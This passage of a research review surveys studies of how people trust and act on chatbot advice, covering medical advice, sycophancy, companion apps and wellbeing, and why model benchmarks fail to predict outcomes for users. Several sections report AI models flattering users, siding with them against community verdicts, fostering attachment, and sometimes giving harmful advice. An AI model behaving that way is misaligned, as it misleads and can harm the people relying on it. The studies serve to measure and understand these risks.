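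A good track record also increased trust in GPT-5 more than trust in human advisors. On the final question, 90% of participants adopted GPT-5's answer if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. The human advisors were other participants rather than experts, which may partly explain the difference. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

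Human advisors did worst when they had to defend a false answer that they had at first rejected. In those cases, they persuaded only 26% of participants on the final question. A poor argument is a useful warning to the listener, and GPT-5's users had fewer such warnings because it could argue fluently for either side. But the human advisors were amateurs, so this comparison doesn't show that people would rely on a chatbot more than on a doctor or pharmacist.

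The experiments are good evidence that people struggle to learn how reliable a chatbot is without feedback, since the result appeared twice, including under random assignment. They are weaker evidence of how often real users follow bad advice, because participants had no money or health at stake and may have treated the questions as a game. The first three experiments used students at one university, and all five conversations took place in a single session. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have learned more about it, or may just have grown used to it.

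Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the model was also instructed to lie. Commercial assistants are not wrong every time, and an honest one that makes a mistake might express doubt or back down. In 8% of the conversations in which GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had to argue for a falsehood, they abandoned their assigned position. On the other hand, the researchers could reveal the right answers to quiz questions within minutes. Many decisions about health, money or relationships have no such answer, so the feedback that helped participants would often be missing.

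### Medical answers and fluent explanations

Medical studies also find that trust in AI advice is only weakly related to its accuracy. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) asked laypeople to judge answers to questions from HealthTap, an online service where doctors answer the public's questions. *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The AI answers came from GPT-3, a much older model than those people use now. Four doctors checked 150 of these answers and rated 56% as highly accurate and the rest as less accurate.

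The researchers recruited 300 people, 100 for each of three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, participants rated each answer without knowing its source.

| | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
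| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the less accurate AI answers almost as much as the accurate ones, and at least as much as the doctors' answers. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance. But participants were imagining themselves as patients, so the study cannot show what they would have done about their own symptoms.

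The good and bad answers also differed less than their labels suggest. An answer counted as less accurate even if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The doctors knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other doctors to rate the same AI answers and the HealthTap doctors' answers without knowing the source, and these doctors found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the less accurate answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label implied, which would make participants' trust in them less alarming.

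The HealthTap answers also weren't a fair sample of medical care. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors usually write these answers voluntarily and may aim to be useful rather than thorough. The study is better evidence that laypeople can't easily spot a doubtful answer than that they prefer AI to their own doctor.

A larger study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 measured decisions as well as opinions. Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people, ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians, an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's department at Columbia (DBMI), explanations from a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the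 AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained bad advice convincingly, while medical students deferred more to its mistakes.

If both figures are changes in percentage points, explanations would help laypeople on average as long as the AI was right more than about 62% of the time:

13 × 0.62 ≈ 21 × 0.38

An accurate tool could therefore produce more correct diagnoses overall while making each of its mistakes more convincing. Whether that is better on balance depends on how much harm the mistakes do, as with Assistants A and B. For example, missing a skin cancer is usually much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

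Xu attributes the physicians' resilience to experts' ability to check an explanation against what they already know, whereas laypeople treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people notice false answers mainly when they are confident of the true one. However, participants in that study who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, while those who enjoyed thinking hard were. This does not necessarily conflict with the physicians' resilience, because rating oneself as knowledgeable about physics is very different from practising medicine for years.

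### When agreement earns trust

Personal advice is different because there may be no right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about moral advice and adds that people may examine an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. Researchers can't calculate Schemmer's ratios for a question such as whether to forgive a brother. They can still compare the advice with what most people would say, and test whether the advice makes users more willing to repair a relationship.

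*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

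The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read an answer that either supported them or agreed with the community's verdict against them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

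Participants trusted the supportive answers more, even in the imagined conflicts where most people on the forum would have called those answers wrong. In both the imagined conflicts and the live conversations, supportive answers raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 6 to 8% and in its integrity by 6 to 9%, and made participants 13% more inclined to use it again. After live conversations, participants who received supportive answers thought themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who received disapproving answers. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined conflicts.

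The researchers also asked participants to write a letter to the other person in the conflict. Only 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although the letters were part of the experiment and nobody had to face the person they had hurt.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, one chatbot in the live conversations had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may therefore have disliked the critical chatbot more than they liked the flattering one. The live conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some people may have been right to think better of themselves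 afterwards.

The trust results are still strong evidence against judging advice on personal conflicts by how much users trust it. In the imagined conflicts, people put more trust in the answer that most others thought wrong. Jones and colleagues found something similar with factual questions, where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were more likely to persuade people when their opening message included flattery. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure it was the cause.

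### What helps people judge advice

Feedback has the best evidence behind it. In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, it cut the share of people who followed a consistently wrong model from 48% to 21%. But among people whose model had always been right, 67% followed its wrong final answer with feedback, compared with 38% without. Feedback that confirms a chatbot's reliability can therefore make people more likely to accept its rare errors. Feedback also did not consistently lead people to the right answer. In Experiment 1, accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

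Feedback might also make people reject good advice. Experiment 3 couldn't test this because the model's final answer was always wrong. In Experiment 4, participants rejected 22% of GPT-5's correct answers to the final question, but they all received feedback, so there was no comparison group to show how much of this under-reliance the feedback caused.

Feedback is also hard to provide outside a laboratory. The woman who looks after her father could ask a pharmacist to check a dose, but someone who took a chatbot's advice about a job interview may never learn why they were turned down. The most practical form of feedback may be for developers to show people real examples of a chatbot's mistakes on the subject they are asking about.

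An app could also easily ask for the user's own guess before showing its answer. Xu reports that laypeople and physicians both deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own diagnosis. Asking first would probably help physicians more than laypeople, whose guesses may be no better than chance, and it would be a bad idea in an emergency.

Warnings and labels look much weaker. Jones and colleagues warned all their participants that the advisor might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically. In Experiment 2, 89% still followed a model that had been wrong four times. Since everyone got the warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little, but it clearly didn't solve most of the problem.

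Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an answer came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although an AI had written all the answers. The AI label reduced trust but did not significantly weaken the effect of flattery on participants' judgement of themselves. A less human tone did not protect them either. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, labels naming the source also had little effect on most ratings. A developer that measured only trust might wrongly conclude that its label had made users harder to mislead.

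A chatbot could instead say how uncertain it is about each answer. Xu wants health chatbots to tell users plainly when they should not rely heavily on an answer. An older experiment that Jones and colleagues discuss offers some indirect support. People estimated the dates of historical events with help from an advisor, and they learned how good the advisor was without any feedback, perhaps because it gave a range of years with each estimate and a very wide range suggested ignorance. Jones and colleagues did not vary how much doubt their model expressed, so their experiments can't show how well expressing uncertainty would work in conversation.

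The benefit would depend on whether the chatbot expressed doubt mainly about its wrong answers. Suppose Assistant B, which gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, adds a general warning to everything, and its users respond by rejecting a fifth of its answers at random. They avoid acting on 10 wrong answers but also miss 190 right ones, so the warning is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. Suppose instead that B expresses doubt about 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and users reject only those. They avoid acting on 30 wrong answers and miss about 48 right ones, so expressing doubt is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 1.6 times the good.

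Links to sources could help in a different way, by letting users check a particular answer. The experiments by Jones, Shekar and Cheng and their colleagues did not test this. A link can reduce over-reliance only if people open it and understand what they find, and it could increase it if they treat the link itself as proof. To find out, researchers would have to add sources to both right and wrong answers and measure how often users followed each kind of answer.

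## Do people act on chatbot advice, and how do they fare?

Most people who discuss a personal problem with a chatbot later say they followed its advice. Randomised trials of general-purpose models have found little effect on average wellbeing weeks later, but they mostly compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another rather than with no chatbot.

### Following the advice

Laboratory experiments on reliance end when participants give their last answer, so they cannot show what people do with advice at home. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked participants two to three weeks later what they had done. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or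 relationships) and answered 16 questions about it.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Participants in eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The ninth, a control group, spent the same time talking to it about a hobby or interest. The eight advice groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific steps or general advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and survey answers. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up.

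In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The hobby figure is high because GPT-4o gave advice there too, making about four suggestions in every ten exchanges, so someone who tried a board game it recommended could truthfully say they had followed its advice. The 75.6% is therefore less striking, since well over half of the hobby group also reported following the chatbot's advice.

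These figures are based on participants' own reports. Some participants may have forgotten what they did, or wanted to seem cooperative to researchers who were clearly interested in the advice. The hobby group is a partial check on this because its members had similar reasons to exaggerate, but people may feel more pressure to claim progress on their health than on a hobby.

The gap of 16 percentage points also doesn't show how many people acted differently because of the chatbot. Some would have done the same thing without its advice, and the hobby group can't show how many because its members could report only on advice about hobbies.

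Of the three settings, only personal details made a detectable difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were no more likely to follow specific steps than general advice. They followed advice more often when the model flattered them or seemed to seek their approval, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers had not varied flattery at random. Most people acted on the advice even though the researchers had told everyone to treat it with caution.

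Luettgau and colleagues also looked at whether people were more careful when the stakes were higher. They used a language model to grade the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard to reverse and how long it would take. Participants followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Even among those who rated their own problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

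The researchers conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. This is slightly stronger than the evidence allows. Most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, and the estimate suggested that people were less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, although it was also compatible with no difference. Following good advice about a serious problem is also sensible. Someone told to see a doctor about chest pain should be more willing to comply than someone told to try a new breakfast. To show that people relied on GPT-4o too much, the trial would have had to give some of them bad advice, which the researchers had taken care to prevent.

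### The messages that the filter blocked

Before the trial, clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors rated thousands of examples of advice on a scale from safe to severely harmful. The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model as a filter. During the trial, the filter checked each of GPT-4o's messages before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o wrote a replacement for any message the filter flagged.

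The researchers reviewed the flagged messages afterwards and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, these messages would have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants, or just under 1%.

The trial cannot show what happens to people who receive harmful advice, because the researchers blocked all the harmful advice that they knew about. It tested GPT-4o with a safeguard that ordinary users did not have. The 0.09% figure may also be too low, since the reviewers looked only at messages that the filter flagged. The filter classified 96% of its test examples correctly, but the researchers had first removed examples on which the experts clearly disagreed, and the experts disagreed often. The filter may have done worse on borderline advice, which people with messy personal problems probably tend to get.

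Even without the filter, the trial's average results would hardly have changed. Suppose that the 22 people had seen the harmful messages, that 17 of them had followed the advice, and that each had lost a whole point on the trial's wellbeing score, a very large drop. The average loss across all participants would have been:

17 ÷ 2,302 ≈ 0.007 points

The trial could not have detected a change that small. It found no effect on average wellbeing, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed, with or without a filter.

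The instructions that emphasised safety did not reduce the rate of harmful advice, although they led GPT-4o to give slightly less advice overall. There were too few harmful messages to conclude that such instructions never work, but the result is a reason not to treat a developer's safety instructions as evidence that its model follows them, especially when the developer could check the model's messages.

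### Mood after a chat and wellbeing weeks later

Participants in the UK trial answered questions about their mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower, relative to their starting scores, than people who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02 points, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

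The early difference is weak evidence against seeking advice. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes discussing a failing marriage is likely to feel worse than someone who has been chatting about gardening, but may have used the time better. The later result matters more, and it will disappoint anyone who expected the advice to help.

However, both groups had talked to a chatbot, so the comparison would show no difference if the two kinds of conversation were equally good or equally bad for people. Wellbeing in both groups was roughly back where it started by the follow-up, which makes a large lasting benefit unlikely. But the trial can't show whether people would have done better by ringing a friend or doing nothing.

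The participants' own opinions would have suggested a greater benefit. Those who followed the advice rated it about one point more helpful on a five-point scale than those who did not, and their wellbeing improved more. The same was true of people who followed tips about their hobbies. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. Either way, a company that collected testimonials from users who had taken its chatbot's advice would probably overestimate how much the advice had helped.

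One conversation may also be too little to change anyone's life, and three later trials tested repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used steering, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity, to make a model act more or less eager to befriend people. At one extreme it joked, confided and claimed experiences of its own, and at the other it was cold and formal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that affirmed people's views, stayed neutral or challenged them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested chatbots that had information about the user.

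| | Relationship-seeking trial | Sycophancy trial | Personalisation trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,028 UK adults | 1,364 US adults | 992 adults |
| Conversations | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | 12 over three weeks | 15–20 minutes a day for five days |
| Random assignment | Five degrees of relationship-seeking; personal or political topics; memory of earlier chats or none | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot | Memory of earlier chats, a profile from a survey, or neither |
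| Finished | 89% | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without | 90% of those who started |

In the month-long trial, people's mood after a chat was about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, there was no detectable difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from each other). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, so any average effect on emotional health was tiny.

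Similarly, participants in the sycophancy trial felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the other two, but their emotional wellbeing over the three weeks was no different.

Mood straight after a chat was therefore a poor guide to later wellbeing. People in the UK advice trial felt worse at first than the comparison group, and people in the other two trials felt better, but none of these differences lasted. A developer that chose between versions of a chatbot by asking users how they felt at the end of a conversation would be relying on a feeling that soon wears off. Certainty and agitation, which Morrin and colleagues also want researchers to record, might better predict later trouble.

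Discussing personal and emotional matters with the model left people with slightly worse emotional health after a month than discussing British politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the model only once. Compared with them, the people who discussed politics did somewhat better and those who discussed their emotions did about the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm but took time that people could have spent on something better. The conclusion is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

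### Attachment to the chatbot and to other people

Wellbeing scores may miss changes that matter. In the month-long trial, relationship-seeking models became less appealing, while people grew more attached to them. At the first session, participants rated these models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased more steeply with relationship-seeking models. Those who had used these models also expressed more interest in future AI companionship, by about 6 points out of 100.

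Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less. They found that moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment, while the most effusive model put people off. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already friendlier than the unadjusted model in their trial, and was closest to the setting that produced the most attachment.

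The researchers measured behaviour as well as self-reported feelings. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye reported more sadness at parting. But on average, relationship-seeking models did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest model. The behavioural evidence is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

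In the sycophancy trial, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions at the end of each week than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, but they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to the contrast between a chatbot that always seems to understand and friends who sometimes don't.

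This study is better evidence about flattery than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues because it used a neutral chatbot for comparison, while theirs compared a supportive chatbot with a disapproving one. The researchers had to use a second model to remove leftover praise from the neutral chatbot's answers. The effect on social satisfaction was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had planned to treat it as exploratory. The effect might grow over a year or disappear as the novelty wears off.

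The comparison also measures only the added effect of sycophancy. The neutral chatbot might itself have raised or lowered people's satisfaction with their friends. The trial did include a group with no chatbot, but 16% of people with a chatbot dropped out, compared with 10% of those without one. If some people left because they found the conversations tiresome or upsetting, those who stayed would look more content than everyone originally assigned a chatbot. The three chatbot groups lost similar shares of people, so comparisons between them are more reliable.

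In the personalisation trial, participants asked a chatbot for advice about relationships every day. Over the week, all three groups came to feel closer to their chatbot, think it more competent and be more willing to take its advice. The researchers found no sign that personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot. The groups whose chatbot had memory or no personal information also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but the group whose chatbot had a profile from the survey did not.

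Participants were randomly assigned to different chatbots, so the study can show the effect of adding a profile or a memory. But because everyone had a chatbot, it cannot show whether using one made people feel closer to it or less comfortable with human advice. Answering the same questions every day may have changed some answers. The analysis also covered only people who finished all five sessions, and those who disliked their chatbot from the start may have been more likely to drop out.

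Personalisation also had inconsistent effects on how readily people took advice. In the UK advice trial, people followed advice slightly more often when the model had information about them. In the personalisation trial, they were at first less willing to take advice from either personalised chatbot. The chatbot with memory had no memories to draw on during the first day, so Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the difference may have come from the wording of its instructions.

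The personalisation trial also gives a reason to be careful with self-report. The researchers counted personal disclosures in the transcripts, and the number rose faster among people whose chatbot had memory, but those people did not report revealing more than anyone else. If people can misjudge what they told a chatbot that same day, they may also misjudge how far they followed its advice two weeks ago.

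### A year on Character.AI

These trials involved much less use than the cases that worry clinicians. Twenty ten-minute conversations total 3 hours and 20 minutes, and someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would exceed that on the second night. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, add that people in a trial talk at set times and know researchers are recording them, so they may behave differently from people who use a chatbot whenever they like. They also note that some kinds of people are more willing to join such a study.

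Researchers can instead follow people who already use the product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. People who used its characters intensively at first tended to do so a year later, and later used them more for companionship. More engaged users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

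The researchers estimate the size of this pathway by multiplying its two links. For intensity of use, a difference of one standard deviation went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The association is therefore very small. The researchers also found no significant direct link between how people used the chatbot at the start and their wellbeing a year later, after allowing for earlier wellbeing and later use.

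The Character.AI study was observational, and the order of events is unclear because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with later chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone who lost touch with friends after moving to a new city and then turned to a chatbot for company would fit the results as well as someone who neglected friends for the chatbot. The sycophancy trial found no fall in time spent with others, but it lasted three weeks and varied only the chatbot's style. Both findings could be right if chatbots take months to displace time with other people, or if lonely people use companions more.

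Only 439 people, or 37%, completed the second survey, largely because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the site that recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the first survey, had used Character.AI less intensively and were more often single than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues estimated how likely each kind of person was to return and adjusted their results accordingly. This helps with differences they measured at the start, but it cannot fully correct for what happened to people afterwards. The study would understate the harm if heavy users whose lives got much worse tended to drop out, and overstate it if users who made new friends deleted both the app and their account on the survey site.

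### Apps designed to improve wellbeing

Results are more favourable for products designed to improve wellbeing. Flourish is an app with a chatbot called Sunnie, which talks to users about their day and recommends activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use Flourish for six weeks or to wait.

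By the sixth week, students with the app reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion than those without it. Their loneliness fell faster and their sense of belonging rose. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress. Most of the positive results only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so one or two may be due to chance.

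Because the Flourish trial used a waiting list as its control, it could test whether people with the product do better than people without it, which the UK advice trial could not. A benefit is also easier to find against a waiting list. The researchers told the students with the app that it was science-based, so some may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly, while students on the waiting list had no such reason to expect improvement. The UK trial might also have found a benefit if it had compared advice with a waiting list, and the Flourish trial might have found a smaller one if its control group had used a hobby chatbot.

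The trial also didn't measure the chatbot's effect separately from that of the rest of the app, and students might have gained as much from a printed list of the same activities. About 66% of students answered all four surveys, but similar shares of both groups answered the last one, so dropout is less likely to explain the difference between the groups. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

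The evidence for Ash, Slingshot AI's wellness chatbot, is weaker. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,284 new users in the app when they started and again four weeks later. Their life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and their rating of their sleep rose from 4.38 to 5.02. They also left home slightly more often. The improvements ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. Two of the study's authors work for Slingshot AI, including Thomas Hull, who defended wellness products to the FDA's committee.

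The study had no control group, and people often download such an app when life is going unusually badly. Many would feel better a month later without it, an effect known as regression to the mean. The participants' low initial scores make this a real possibility, as the researchers acknowledge.

The study also included only people who were still answering questions in the app after four weeks. Suppose everyone starts with a life satisfaction of 5, then half improve to 6 and keep using the app, while the other half decline to 4 and delete it. The overall average is still 5, but a study of those who stayed would report a gain of one point. People may also leave because they feel well and no longer need help, which would bias the result in the other direction. Nobody knows which happened here, but the participants used Ash more than a random sample of its users did, and half of them used it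 on at least 19 of the 28 days.

People who used the app more often improved slightly more, but frequency of use explained little more than 1% of the variation in their later scores. Feeling better may also have given people the energy to keep using the app.

A control group can reveal benefits that would otherwise be missed, as well as show that apparent benefits have other causes. In the Flourish trial, mindfulness (attention to the present moment) stayed level among students with the app but fell among those still waiting for it, perhaps because exams were approaching. If the trial had followed only the app's users, the app would have seemed to do nothing for mindfulness.

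### People who got worse

Some people can get worse even when the average doesn't change, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many participants got worse on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. One definition of getting worse was moving from below to above the score that suggests a clinical problem, and the other was a rise of at least two points. About 6–8% of participants got worse in every group, including the hobby group.

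This shows why individual stories can mislead. Over any few weeks, some people become more depressed or anxious, and many of them will have used a chatbot recently. A newspaper could have found dozens of people in this trial who felt worse after asking GPT-4o for advice, though the trial gives no reason to think the advice was the cause.

But the comparison is too rough to rule out a modest increase in the share of people who got worse. The hobby group had only about 256 people, so 7% is 18 people, and chance could easily move that percentage by two or three points. A two-point increase among the roughly 2,000 people who received advice would mean about 40 more people getting worse. Even if the rates were equal, the advice could have harmed some people and helped a similar number, as Kallus's work on individual effects implies.

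In the month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less, and whether they came to want it more or less. They describe the 23% who wanted it more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

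"Dependency" here is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis. Wanting was measured by how sad people felt when conversations ended, so someone who grew a little sadder and a little more bored each week could fall into this group without having any trouble in their life. The pattern also appeared among people with the relationship-avoiding models. However, its link to friendlier models is based on random assignment, and it shows an effect on some users that did not appear in the average health scores. Researchers would have to follow the same people for longer to find out whether the pattern is an early sign of harm, by checking whether those who showed it later lost sleep, saw less of their friends or found it hard to stop.

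## Do tests on models predict harm to users?

Tests on models can find dangerous answers before anyone acts on them, but a high score does not mean people will do well with the chatbot's help. In a large medical trial, chatbots tested alone named a relevant condition almost every time, while people using the same chatbots did so only about a third of the time.

### How a safety test is built

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to users aged 13 to 17. Its method has five steps, and many other tests follow a similar pattern.

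1. Experts write scenarios. Clinicians wrote 106 for this test, and described each teenager's history, the support available to them and what a safe answer should include. A second clinician checked that each scenario was realistic.
2. The researchers decide what the chatbot will read. The simplest choice is a fixed prompt, which every chatbot receives word for word. This makes comparison easy, but the conversation ends after one answer. Mock and colleagues used a simulated user instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges and responded to whatever the chatbot wrote.
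3. A rubric sets out what counts as a failure. This one has 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot diagnoses a mental illness or misses an indirect sign of suicide risk.
4. An LLM judge applies the rubric. The researchers generated 32,555 conversations. A clinician who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 5,000 hours, so Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked them.
5. Clinicians check the judge. Ten clinicians marked 30 simulated conversations themselves, and the researchers compared their marks with the judge's.

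These tests score the text that chatbots produce. Anyone who uses the score as evidence of safety assumes that chatbots with better scores leave their users better off. To check this, researchers have to give the same scenarios to the chatbots alone and to people using the chatbots.

### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues did this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including the sudden headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

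The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Their answer about conditions was correct if it included at least one on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions.

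| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

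People who used a chatbot were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of care. About 43% of these choices were right, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

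The chatbots seem to have worsened people's understanding of their symptoms, although a test of the models alone would have suggested that they would greatly improve it. Participants who had used GPT-4o were nonetheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

### Where the information was lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they read the whole scenario, but in about 69% when they talked with participants. Participants named one in about a third of their final answers. Some information was therefore lost both on its way to the model and on its way back to the participant.

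Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The two people who got opposite advice about the headache had both described a terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one GPT-4o sent to emergency care had mentioned that the pain came on suddenly. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a doctor would probably have asked the other person whether the pain came on suddenly.

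Participants also faced a difficult choice among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The scoring exaggerates this second loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, even alongside wrong ones, so a model that suggested several conditions had more chances to be right than a participant who wrote down one. But the control group was scored the same way as the chatbot users and still did better.

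It is less clear how well the results apply to people who are actually ill. Someone in pain knows more about the pain than a paid volunteer who has read a description of it, and has a stronger reason to answer questions carefully. But they may be too frightened to describe it well.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often report their models' scores on medical exams. Bean and colleagues tested each model on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people had done when they used the same model for the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

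The researchers then repeated the trial with simulated patients. GPT-4o read a scenario, played the patient, consulted one of the three models and answered the same questions as the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time, better than the human participants on both measures.

The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. When they did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing the level of care, people did only two or three points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' scores and people's scores. The simulated patients were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

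These comparisons are rough, partly because MedQA had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on the type of bleed that causes the headache. Scores from so few questions vary by chance, which would partly hide any real relationship. The comparisons also mostly concern which scenarios go badly. With only three models, the trial could not establish whether a model with a much higher exam score would help people more overall. The trial is still strong evidence against using an exam score, or success with simulated patients, to estimate how people will do.

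### Newer models
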